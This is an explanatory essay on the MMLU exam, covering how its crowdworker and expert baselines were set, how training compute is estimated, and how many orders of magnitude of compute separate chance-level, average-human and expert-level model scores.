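# Training compute between chance, average test-taker and expert scores on MMLU-style exams

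## The exam, the compute axis and the question

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of the questions come from exams that people take, so human and model scores can share one scale. Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train it. On a graph of exam score against training compute, each human score is a height. The horizontal distance between the points where models reach two of these heights measures how much more compute it takes to get from one level of human performance to the other.

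### How MMLU works

Hendrycks and colleagues built the exam because models had quickly passed the human level on older tests. This took about a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and no longer on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Those tests mostly measured skill with language, whereas MMLU was meant to cover subjects that people have to study. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions, or for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Several subjects appear at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology draws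 on practice questions for a professional exam in the field.

Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, 1,540 are for tuning, and 14,079 make up the test proper, with at least 100 in every subject. (Those figures add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

In one short High School Statistics question, a student named Jonathan scores 80 on an exam, which puts him at the 90th percentile. Everyone then gets five extra points, and the examinee must choose whether Jonathan is now at the 80th, 85th, 90th or 95th percentile. He is still at the 90th, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Many questions are much harder. One in Professional Medicine describes a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the examinee must identify the damaged blood vessel responsible.

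Hendrycks and colleagues test a model by giving it a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then up to five solved examples, then the new question with its four options and the word "Answer:". The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The scoring program takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's answer. The solved examples show the model the format but don't change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this use of examples few-shot testing.

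The procedure gives the model no room for working, so even on a calculation question it must give the letter immediately. The model also never leaves a question blank, so one with no relevant knowledge will score about 25%. Over 14,079 questions, a pure guesser would score within 0.7 percentage points of 25% about nineteen times in twenty. In a single subject with 100 questions, the same margin is more than eight points, so scores for individual subjects are much less reliable than the total.

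### Training compute and the factor of ten

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Developers do not always publish the figure, but it can be estimated with a rule of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

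The reasoning is short. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. When a model turns text into a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to nudge every parameter so that the prediction improves. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, another 4N. So each token costs 6N, and the whole run costs

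training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a convenient example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports both inputs, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's appendix gives 3.14 × 10^23, using the slightly more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need 3,640 days for that, or almost ten years. D counts all the tokens a model processes, including repeats. In training, GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

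Numbers this large are easier to compare by ratio. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, and the number of OOMs between two models is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their compute. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest took 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP and the largest, GPT-3, took 3.14 × 10^23. The ratio is about 1,400, so the two are 3.1 OOMs apart.

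An estimate of a model's compute that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 0.3 OOMs, so a crude rule is good enough here. The rule's best-known omission is part of the compute for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues say attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. The missing term is about 1.4% of GPT-3's forward pass by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which is too little to notice on a logarithmic axis.

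The choice of which parameters to count matters more, at least for small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into numbers. The 2022 Chinchilla study of how to divide compute between model size and data included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this difference. The table makes up well under 1% of GPT-3 but close to a third of the smallest of the eight models, and dropping it would shift that smallest model by about 0.17 OOMs on the compute axis.

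Researchers still use the rule, with adjustments for newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only those active parameters in N. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the compute for that stage separately, because generating the answers and checking them against a reference model each take an extra forward pass.

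Compute makes a better axis than model size alone because it also reflects the amount of training data. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3. But its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, and *UberWeb* estimates its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's. Regulators use compute too. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as an indicative threshold for "general-purpose" models that generate language or images. GPT-3's training compute is about three times that threshold.

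### Effective compute

Raw FLOP counts treat an operation in 2020 and one in 2026 as equal, even though better training methods get more capability from the same amount of compute. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. An early version, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), compares the compute used to train a 2018 model with the compute needed to scale up 2012 methods to the same capability. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines it as software times physical compute, and gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. At that rate, a 2025 run with GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 3.14 × 10^24 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024)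 splits the gain into effective parameters and effective data, as if better methods had enlarged the model and its training text. However, a single multiplier is a simplification. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most individual innovations brought small gains at any scale, and the evidence suggests that the larger improvements depend on how much compute a developer starts with, so the same new method may help a large training run more than a small one.

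### Why the curve is S-shaped

Training compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis because each tenfold increase reduces a model's loss by about the same proportion. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, if developers divide the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP reduces loss by the same 11% as going from 10^23 to 10^24, with a thousandth of the additional compute. Equal steps on the axis thus represent equal proportional improvements in prediction, as long as the trend holds. Kaplan and colleagues point out that it can't hold forever, because loss has to level off before it reaches zero.

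Exam scores don't follow a power law, since they have a floor at 25% and a ceiling at 100%. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures over five orders of magnitude of compute. Average scores on MMLU and on another collection of tasks fit an S-shaped curve fairly well when plotted against adjusted compute. Adjusted compute is the amount that would produce a model's estimated loss if its developers had split that compute optimally between parameters and data. Predictions from the curves up to one order of magnitude ahead were off by six percentage points on average. Scores on individual tasks were more erratic than the averages.

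We can explain the shape if we suppose that each question has a threshold, an amount of compute below which models guess and above which they answer correctly. A few thresholds are very low, a few are very high, and most are in between. The score stays near 25% until compute reaches the lowest thresholds, rises quickly through the middle range, and flattens when only the hardest questions are left. Real models aren't so orderly, but their average score over thousands of questions can follow much the same curve.

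One standard curve with that shape is

accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where x is the logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint of the climb and k is its steepness. The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. Going from 85% to 95% takes about 2.3 times as many OOMs as going from 60% to 70%, whatever the values of k and m, although both are gains of ten points. So the compute between two human scores depends on where on the curve they fall as well as on how many points separate them. At the bottom there is a different difficulty: the curve approaches 25% without ever touching it, and no exact amount of compute marks the place where guessing stops.

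### The question

The question is how many factors of ten in training compute lie between models that score at chance, models that match ordinary people and models that match experts. Answering it requires a definition of each level. "Ordinary people" is the hardest to define, because the unspecialised crowdworkers who scored 34.5% on MMLU are a different population from the candidates who sit a medical licensing exam.

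The count has become part of an argument about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from significant to transformative capability. Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Davidson starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. He admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he also distinguishes the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their impact on the world, which regulation and other bottlenecks might delay for decades.

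In Davidson's framework, takeoff time is roughly a distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute divided by the speed at which developers add OOMs. An exam that both people and models have taken lets us measure the distance across at least one part of the range of human performance. If the distance that matters is short, people may have little time to notice warning signs, or to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but do not yet pose the same threat.

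## What the human scores on MMLU measure

Hendrycks and colleagues published two human scores for MMLU. Unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, answered MMLU questions and scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using results from other exams and, where they had no results, guesses.

### Crowdworkers and the 34.5%

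Hendrycks and colleagues report the crowdworker score in one sentence. They do not give the number of workers, the questions each worker answered, the pay, the time limit or the rules on looking things up. They also do not say whether the score is an average of individual scores or the result of a vote among several workers. Probably no one took the whole exam, since 14,079 questions at one minute each would take 235 hours, or almost six working weeks.

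A score of 34.5% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If workers either know an answer or pick at random among the four options, a worker with this score knows about one in eight answers (12.7%) and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. That is plausible for this exam. Almost any adult can answer the Elementary Mathematics question about how many teams of five 30 basketball players will make. Far fewer can identify the false statement about the lanthanides, a group of metallic elements, or find the amount on which a hypothetical taxpayer owes a penalty.

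Carelessness could produce the same score, though. If half the workers clicked at random to finish quickly, the other half must have averaged 44%. GPT-3's score of 43.9% would then be level with the attentive workers' average instead of nine points ahead.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Mechanical Turk workers' low score on MMLU owes more to missing knowledge than to missing effort. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compares its own model, Gopher, with Mechanical Turk workers on RACE, a multiple-choice reading comprehension exam in which workers can find the answers in the passage. The workers scored 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school questions, so they plainly read them. They were not necessarily the same people who took MMLU, and the checks on their work may have been stricter.

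We should expect people to lack knowledge when they answer questions outside their own fields. Some of the workers may well have been accountants, but Professional Accounting makes up only 2% of the test, so an accountant given a random selection of questions would rarely see one on accounting. A candidate for the medical licensing exam, by contrast, chose medicine, got into medical school, passed its courses and then revised for that particular exam. Most of the gap between such a candidate and a crowdworker comes from years of study, so it is a poor measure of how much people differ in ability. The 34.5% is therefore best read as a measure of what adults know about 57 subjects without preparing for any of them.

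In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested people on MMLU questions and described the conditions in much more detail. They recruited 650 workers on Prolific, another site for paid online studies, and paid each one $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. Each person answered 12 questions, at least three of them alone and the rest with a chatbot's help. The pool of 396 questions covered Conceptual Physics, Moral Scenarios and three levels of mathematics, and every question had passed two checks for errors. Over 99% of participants passed an attention test.

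Even so, people working alone struggled with mathematics, especially at the high school and college levels. In pilot studies by Chang and colleagues, most participants found the college questions so hard that they tended to accept the chatbot's first answer, and the full study used fewer college questions. These participants had money at stake and were demonstrably paying attention, so their difficulty again suggests a lack of knowledge. However, five subjects heavy on reasoning can't represent all 57, and the study doesn't provide a replacement for the 34.5% figure.

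Poorly documented human scores were a problem before MMLU. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines the human scores for SuperGLUE, an earlier language test, and concludes that they are unreliable. One group of crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour and another $23.75. For some tasks, the human score came from a majority vote of several people. A graph would label that score "human performance", as it would the average score of individuals, but the two can differ a lot. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 94% of the time.

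### Experts and the 89.8%

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% by combining two kinds of figures. For exams with published results, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile. They give the example of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which corresponds to the Professional Medicine questions, where this accuracy is around 87%. For exams without such a figure, they made what they call an "educated guess".

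"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" doesn't list its guesses at expert scores or the subjects that needed them. Some subjects must have needed them, because it is hard to think of an exam whose candidates could supply a 95th percentile for Global Facts, which includes statistics about poverty in different countries, or for Miscellaneous, which includes pop culture. Moral Scenarios is an even harder case. It tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions, so an expert in it is someone who agrees with most people. These three subjects contain about 13% of the test questions. If half the exam rested on guesses that were five points too high on average, the overall estimate of expert accuracy would be 2.5 points too high.

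*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) criticises how many tests claim to measure human-like performance without any data from people. It compared human judgements with the official answers to several common tests and found high levels of disagreement. Only one, a test of simple ethical questions, came close to high agreement, at 88%. MMLU's estimate of human performance does start from real exam results, but nobody has shown that the people who took those exams would score the same on MMLU's selection of questions.

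The 95th percentile also means different things on different exams. On the medical licensing exam it represents an excellent candidate near the start of a medical career, while on an Advanced Placement exam it represents an excellent American high school student. Any professional psychologist should be able to beat that student at High School Psychology. "Expert" therefore covers people with very different amounts of training, and in school-level subjects it sets a lower standard than the word suggests.

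A smaller mismatch comes from the number of answer options. Some source questions apparently had five options, and MMLU kept only four. A candidate who knows some answers, guesses the rest and scores 87% with five options would score about 88% with four. This difference is minor compared with the guesses behind the human scores.

How the subjects are weighted could matter more. Professional Law has 1,534 questions, while several other subjects have only 100. Professional Law contributes 11% of the total score if every question counts equally, but less than 2% if every subject does. An expert estimate for law that was ten points too high would raise the overall figure by 1.1 points in the first case and by 0.2 in the second. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the models' average scores by question, but do not state which weights they used for the expert estimate of 89.8%.

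Some of these qualifications disappeared when other researchers reused the number. In their table of MMLU results, Rae and colleagues list 89.8% as "Average human expert performance" and the crowdworkers as the "Average human rater". The caption describes the expert figure as an estimate for each task from published exam results, averaged over the tasks, and doesn't mention guessing. The average is over subjects, and in the subjects with exam data the figure describes people in the top 5%, but a reader who sees only the table could reasonably take it for the score of an ordinary expert. Rae and colleagues do call it "estimated" in the main text and credit the original paper, so the problem is the labelling.

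Treating 89.8% as the score of an expert is also a problem because nobody is an expert in 57 subjects. If every subject counts equally, someone who scores 89.8% in ten of them and 34.5% in the other 47 would score 44% overall. Someone with a single specialism would score 35.5%, only one point above the crowdworkers. These totals are probably too low for real people, since a doctor who knows anatomy will also know some nutrition, and most graduates remember some school mathematics. But even a very learned person would fall well short of 89.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise this when they suggest that people master several subjects but lack GPT-3's breadth.

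The figure therefore describes a panel of specialists, each answering only the questions in their own field. That standard is sensible for some purposes, such as choosing between a model and a lawyer for legal work, where the lawyer's ignorance of virology is irrelevant. It is less suited to measuring how quickly models pass through the range of human performance, because the upper line marks the combined knowledge of many people, while the lower one marks what individuals know outside their fields. A model that matches the panel has already surpassed every individual in breadth, possibly by a long way.

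Hendrycks and colleagues also use 90% as the expert standard for each subject when they write that models do not match it in any of them. This is too simple, because the expert level varies between subjects, and their own figure for medicine is 87%. We therefore can't use an average to tell when a model crosses the expert level in a particular subject.

### The missing average test-taker

Neither human score on MMLU describes the average test-taker, meaning the mean or median person who sits a given exam. For a licensing exam, this is someone who has studied the subject for years. Such a person is probably closer to what most people imagine when they ask whether a model has reached "human level" in medicine or law.

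The midpoint between the two lines, 62%, is not a sound estimate of the average test-taker's score. Crowdworkers are mostly people who would never sit the medical licensing exam, rather than its weakest candidates, so the midpoint between their score and an outstanding candidate's is not the average of any real group.

We can't work out the average from a 95th-percentile score either, unless we also know how widely the scores spread. Suppose scores on the medical exam follow a bell curve. The 95th percentile is then 1.64 standard deviations above the average, where the standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average. The average candidate would score 74% if the standard deviation were 8 points and 67% if it were 12. Both spreads are invented, but in each case the average candidate scores much closer to the expert than to the crowdworker, as we should expect of someone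 who has studied. Other exams publish their full score distributions, so we don't need to invent a spread for them.

### Faulty questions and the 90% line

MMLU's answer key contains mistakes, which limit how high a test-taker can score by answering correctly. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in total. The 14 annotators, all co-authors of the paper, checked in order whether each question was clear, whether its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option was the one in MMLU's key. They looked for the original source of each question where possible and otherwise consulted textbooks, government websites and similar authorities.

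"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, after weighting each subject by its size. Sampling error alone could shift this by about one percentage point either way. The estimate also depends on the judgement of 14 annotators, who between them can't be specialists in all 57 subjects. When three annotators independently checked five error-prone subjects, they agreed perfectly on which Formal Logic questions had errors but less well on Virology and Human Sexuality.

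The faults fall into several types:

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |

One Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In some College Chemistry questions, part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. In one Virology question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Professional Law questions often omit the jurisdiction, although the right answer can depend on it. Professional Law accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors in the whole exam, because it has so many questions and 18% of those sampled were faulty.

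A faulty question does not always cost the examinee a mark. An examinee who knows everything but has never seen the answer key would lose every question with a wrong key, get a quarter of those with no correct option by luck, and get half of those with two correct options. On an unclear question, the examinee might have to guess, or the intended meaning might be obvious. Adding up the losses gives a ceiling of between 95% and 97%.

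The 90% line is below that ceiling, so an examinee can still reach it honestly. But to score 89.8% overall, an examinee who gets between a quarter and a half of the faulty questions right must answer about 93% to 94% of the sound ones correctly. If the examinee gets only a quarter of the faulty questions right, those questions account for almost half of the marks lost.

The human estimate draws on results from the original exams, which had their own answer keys, so faults introduced while collecting questions for MMLU could not have lowered those results. If a panel of specialists would score 89.8% on sound questions and between 25% and 50% on faulty ones, it would score about 86% or 87% on MMLU as published. Some faults may come from the sources, in which case the original candidates faced them too and the correction should be smaller.

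Error rates in individual subjects can be much higher than the average. In Virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions had errors, and 33 of these had the wrong answer in the key. By the same reasoning as before, an examinee who knew all of virology would score between 50% and 62%, and could reach the 90% "expert" standard on the published exam only by reproducing the key's mistakes. Several leading models of 2024 scored about 60% in Virology, but most of them scored around 90% when Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors.

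Memorisation is one way to score above the ceiling of 95% to 97%, which holds only for examinees that haven't seen the answer key. If the questions and answers appear in a model's training text, the model may give the official answer even when it is wrong. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in Professional Law and Formal Logic, and suggest that this may be a sign of memorisation.

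We can use the S-shaped curve from the previous section to estimate how much these errors affect the compute count. If the curve levels off at 96% instead of 100% and keeps the same steepness, the distance on the compute axis between 34.5% and 89.8% grows by roughly a tenth. Almost all of the increase comes at the top, where the curve flattens. So answer-key errors matter a great deal for a model approaching 90%, but they do not greatly change the total distance between the two human scores.

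### Standards for human scores

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a standard for how AI developers report chemistry and biology tests in their model reports, including comparisons with human scores. Under this standard, a developer that gives a human score should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human score is neither a mean nor the same statistic reported for the model, the developer should briefly justify the choice. A developer with no human score should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

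MMLU appeared five years before this standard and covers much wider subject matter, so it would be unfair to treat the omissions as violations. The list still shows how little we know about the two scores. The next table adds pay to the list and compares both scores with the study by Chang and colleagues.

| Detail | MMLU crowdworkers (34.5%) | MMLU experts (89.8%) | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
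| Number of people | No information | None on MMLU itself | 650 in the main study |
| Who they were | Unspecialised Mechanical Turk workers | Strong candidates for other exams, plus guesses | Prolific workers |
| Questions | No information on who answered which | Other exams, where results existed | 12 each, from a pool of 396 |
| Pay | No information | Does not apply | $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer |
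| Statistic | Accuracy, with no word on averaging or voting | 95th percentile, plus guesses | Mean accuracy |

A model can fall short of a human line on MMLU partly because the test conditions differ. A candidate in an exam hall can work through a calculation on paper, but the standard procedure does not allow a model to do so. Chang and colleagues cite a score of 48% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on High School Mathematics under letter-only scoring, against 84% on MMLU as a whole. When they let the model write out a full response, it did quite well on their mathematics questions.

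Developers have been slow to adopt the newer reporting practices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Cost is not the main obstacle, at least for tests of ordinary people. At the rates Chang and colleagues paid, their 650 participants would have cost less than $5,000 before fees. Experts are more expensive and harder to find, but GPQA, a later science exam, has scores from both specialists and skilled outsiders. A properly documented crowdworker score for MMLU would cost less than expert testing and would settle whether 34.5% reflects what people know or how hard they tried.

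## Where models rise above chance

A model that scores 25% on MMLU may have learned nothing about the subjects, or it may have learned some of the answers but fail to give them in the form the exam requires. The crowdworkers' low score is similarly ambiguous, since it could reflect ignorance or carelessness. The training compute needed to rise above chance is therefore harder to determine than the first published results suggest.

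### The first GPT-3 results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered as Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. With up to five solved examples before each question, Ada scored 25.9%, Babbage 24.9% and Curie 26.0%. Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter model that people usually mean by "GPT-3", scored 43.9%. Without examples, the smaller models again scored around 25% and Davinci scored about 37.7%, so the examples accounted for about a third of Davinci's margin over guessing.

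Ada's and Curie's scores are slightly outside the range expected from random guessing, but this is weak evidence of knowledge. A model that nearly always picks the same letter will score close to the share of questions for which that letter is correct. The results by discipline fit this explanation. In the twelve social science subjects, Ada scored 30.9% and Babbage only 21.6%. Those subjects contain at least 1,200 questions, so random guessing should score within about 2.5 points of 25%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score as low as Babbage's. Babbage probably favoured letters that were seldom correct in those subjects.

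To measure the gap in training compute between the last model at chance and Davinci, we need to know their sizes. OpenAI had described eight sizes of GPT-3 but hadn't said which ones it was selling. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that Babbage had 6.7 billion parameters and Curie had 13 billion. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, later ran the four commercial models on several standard tests and compared their scores with those OpenAI had published for each size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Babbage scored 54.5%. OpenAI had reported 54.7% for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and 67.4% for the one with 6.7 billion.

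The next table shows both sets of sizes. The compute figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which lists them for every size of GPT-3.

| Model | Size and compute according to Hendrycks and colleagues | Size and compute according to EleutherAI | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion, 4.77 × 10^21 FLOP | 350 million, 6.41 × 10^20 FLOP | 25.9% |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion, 1.20 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 billion, 2.38 × 10^21 FLOP | 24.9% |
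| Curie | 13 billion, 2.31 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.7 billion, 1.20 × 10^22 FLOP | 26.0% |
| Davinci | 175 billion, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 175 billion, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | 43.9% |

If Curie had 13 billion parameters, training Davinci took 13.6 times as much compute, or 1.1 OOMs more. If Curie had 6.7 billion, it took 26 times as much, or 1.4 OOMs more.

EleutherAI's sizes are more likely to be right. Its match for Curie is less certain than its match for Babbage, because the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models score within a few points of each other on most of the tests, and EleutherAI says the evidence isn't ironclad. But OpenAI seems to have confirmed the match. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* quotes an OpenAI page that pairs Curie with the 6.7-billion model and Babbage with one of about a billion. This evidence is second-hand,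 but it agrees with the test scores. If these sizes are right, the original study probably never tested the 13-billion GPT-3 on MMLU, so Hendrycks and colleagues' statement that models of up to 13 billion parameters score at chance isn't fully supported by their data.

The crowdworkers' score of 34.5% falls between those of Curie and Davinci. No GPT-3 model between these two was tested, so the results show only that matching the crowdworkers takes less than 1.4 orders of magnitude more training compute than Curie, which was still at chance.

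### UnifiedQA: a better score with a tenth of the compute

UnifiedQA, a model in the same results, is an exception to this pattern. It has 11 billion parameters and scored 48.9%, five points more than Davinci. It is a version of an earlier model, T5, that was fine-tuned, or given a further and much shorter round of training, on questions from older question-answering datasets, which did not include MMLU.

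Brown and colleagues estimate that the 11-billion-parameter T5 took 3.30 × 10^22 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. They count 3 operations per parameter per token instead of the usual 6, because only half of T5's parameters are active for any given token. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning, which probably added little. Davinci used 9.5 times as much compute, or about one OOM more.

The smaller versions of UnifiedQA are even more surprising. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 43.7%, practically the same as Davinci. Its base model took 9.00 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude less than Davinci and also less than Curie, which scored no better than chance. The smallest version, with 60 million parameters, used 1.80 × 10^20 FLOP, less than the smallest GPT-3, and scored 29.3%. That is clearly above chance, so this family must drop to chance at some lower amount of compute.

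The UnifiedQA scores don't jump either. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute between the smallest version and the 3-billion-parameter one, and by 9.2 points per OOM between the 3-billion and 11-billion versions. A straight line between the smallest and 3-billion versions reaches the crowdworkers' 34.5% at about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, 2.6 OOMs below Davinci's training compute.

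Fine-tuning does not fully explain the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned three other small models on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and MMLU's development and validation questions. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, reached 32.4% with about 1.5 billion parameters, while RoBERTa and ALBERT stayed below 28%. They attribute the difference to the larger body of text T5 was trained on.

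The scoring may also have helped UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA writes out an answer in words, and the scoring program picks the option that overlaps most with that answer, whereas the GPT-3 models had to give the letter of an option.

### Knowing an answer and choosing a letter

To give the right letter, a model needs to know the answer, find it among the four options, and connect that option to its letter. If it can't do the last two, its knowledge won't raise its score. A model that knows a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest should score about 44%, which is Davinci's level. If it can't connect options to letters, it will score 25%. Scores could therefore stay flat while knowledge grows steadily from one model to the next, then jump once a model learns to use the letters.

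Researchers can score the exam without answer letters. In answer-text scoring, also called "cloze" scoring or ranked classification, the prompt contains the question but not the list of options. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, and the most probable one counts as the model's choice. The model doesn't have to name an option.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses answer-text scoring to predict the MMLU results of large models from those of small "ladder" models, which have between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters. One formula, fitted to the ladder models, uses a model's size and training data to estimate its loss on the correct answer texts, which is higher when the model assigns them less probability. A second formula converts that loss into accuracy. The method predicted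 48.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 49.0%, and 51.3% for one with 13 billion, which scored 51.6%.

When the same small models answered with letters, they all scored at chance (25%), which gave no basis for prediction. The two large models also began at chance on letters, but their accuracy jumped partway through training, after about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model processed more text per step, and by the 6ND rule the two jumps came at nearly the same compute, about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Both values are very close to Curie's.

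More recent work also finds a delay between knowing facts and answering multiple-choice questions about them, but a shorter one. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when, during training, facts become available in different kinds of task. Completing a sentence with the right fact worked from about 70,000 steps, answering an open question from 85,000, and multiple choice from 99,000. If every step used the same compute, the delay between completion and multiple choice was 0.15 OOMs. Verification came last, near the end of training, although people usually find it easier to recognise a fact than to recall it.

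Answer-text scoring also changes the exam, however, because the model no longer sees the answer options. The human candidates behind the expert estimate saw theirs and could rule some out, and presumably the crowdworkers could too. Placing the crowdworkers' 34.5% on a curve of answer-text scores would therefore compare results from two different exams.

### What practice does to the starting point

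If small models fail because they can't handle the format, practice on other multiple-choice questions should raise their scores above 25% without teaching them much about the 57 subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models (models their developers had not turned into chatbots) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

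The study originally set out to explain why models trained after November 2023 scored about seven points higher on MMLU than older models with the same training compute. Around that time, several developers started to mix questions and instructions into their main training data, or to choose the data by its effect on test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It differs from cheating because the model is trained on the kind of question in the exam, but not necessarily on the exam itself.

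To give all 56 models the same practice, they fine-tuned each one on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' lead fell from 7.3 points to 0.5, which is not statistically significant. The older models gained most, and some went from chance to more than ten points above it. The training set contains 30 million tokens, and each model went through it three times. GPT-3 trained on more than 3,000 times as much text, so the practice can't have taught the models much about law or medicine.

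A second experiment supports the same reading. On HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of grade-school questions, newer models had no real advantage over older ones when the program scored answer texts. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the tests with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. They also made the opposite change to MMLU, replacing letters with answer texts, and the newer models' lead almost vanished. If newer models had simply memorised MMLU's questions, changing the format of two other tests shouldn't have given them the same advantage.

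For the lower end of the axis, the most useful result is how the starting point moves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the older models' scores with a line that is flat and then rises:

accuracy = 25% + α × max(0, log C − log c),

where C is training compute, α is the slope and c is the compute at which scores leave chance. They repeated the fit as practice went on. The last column shows how much of the variation in scores a plain straight line explains, without the flat part.

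| Practice questions | Compute where scores leave chance | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 95% |

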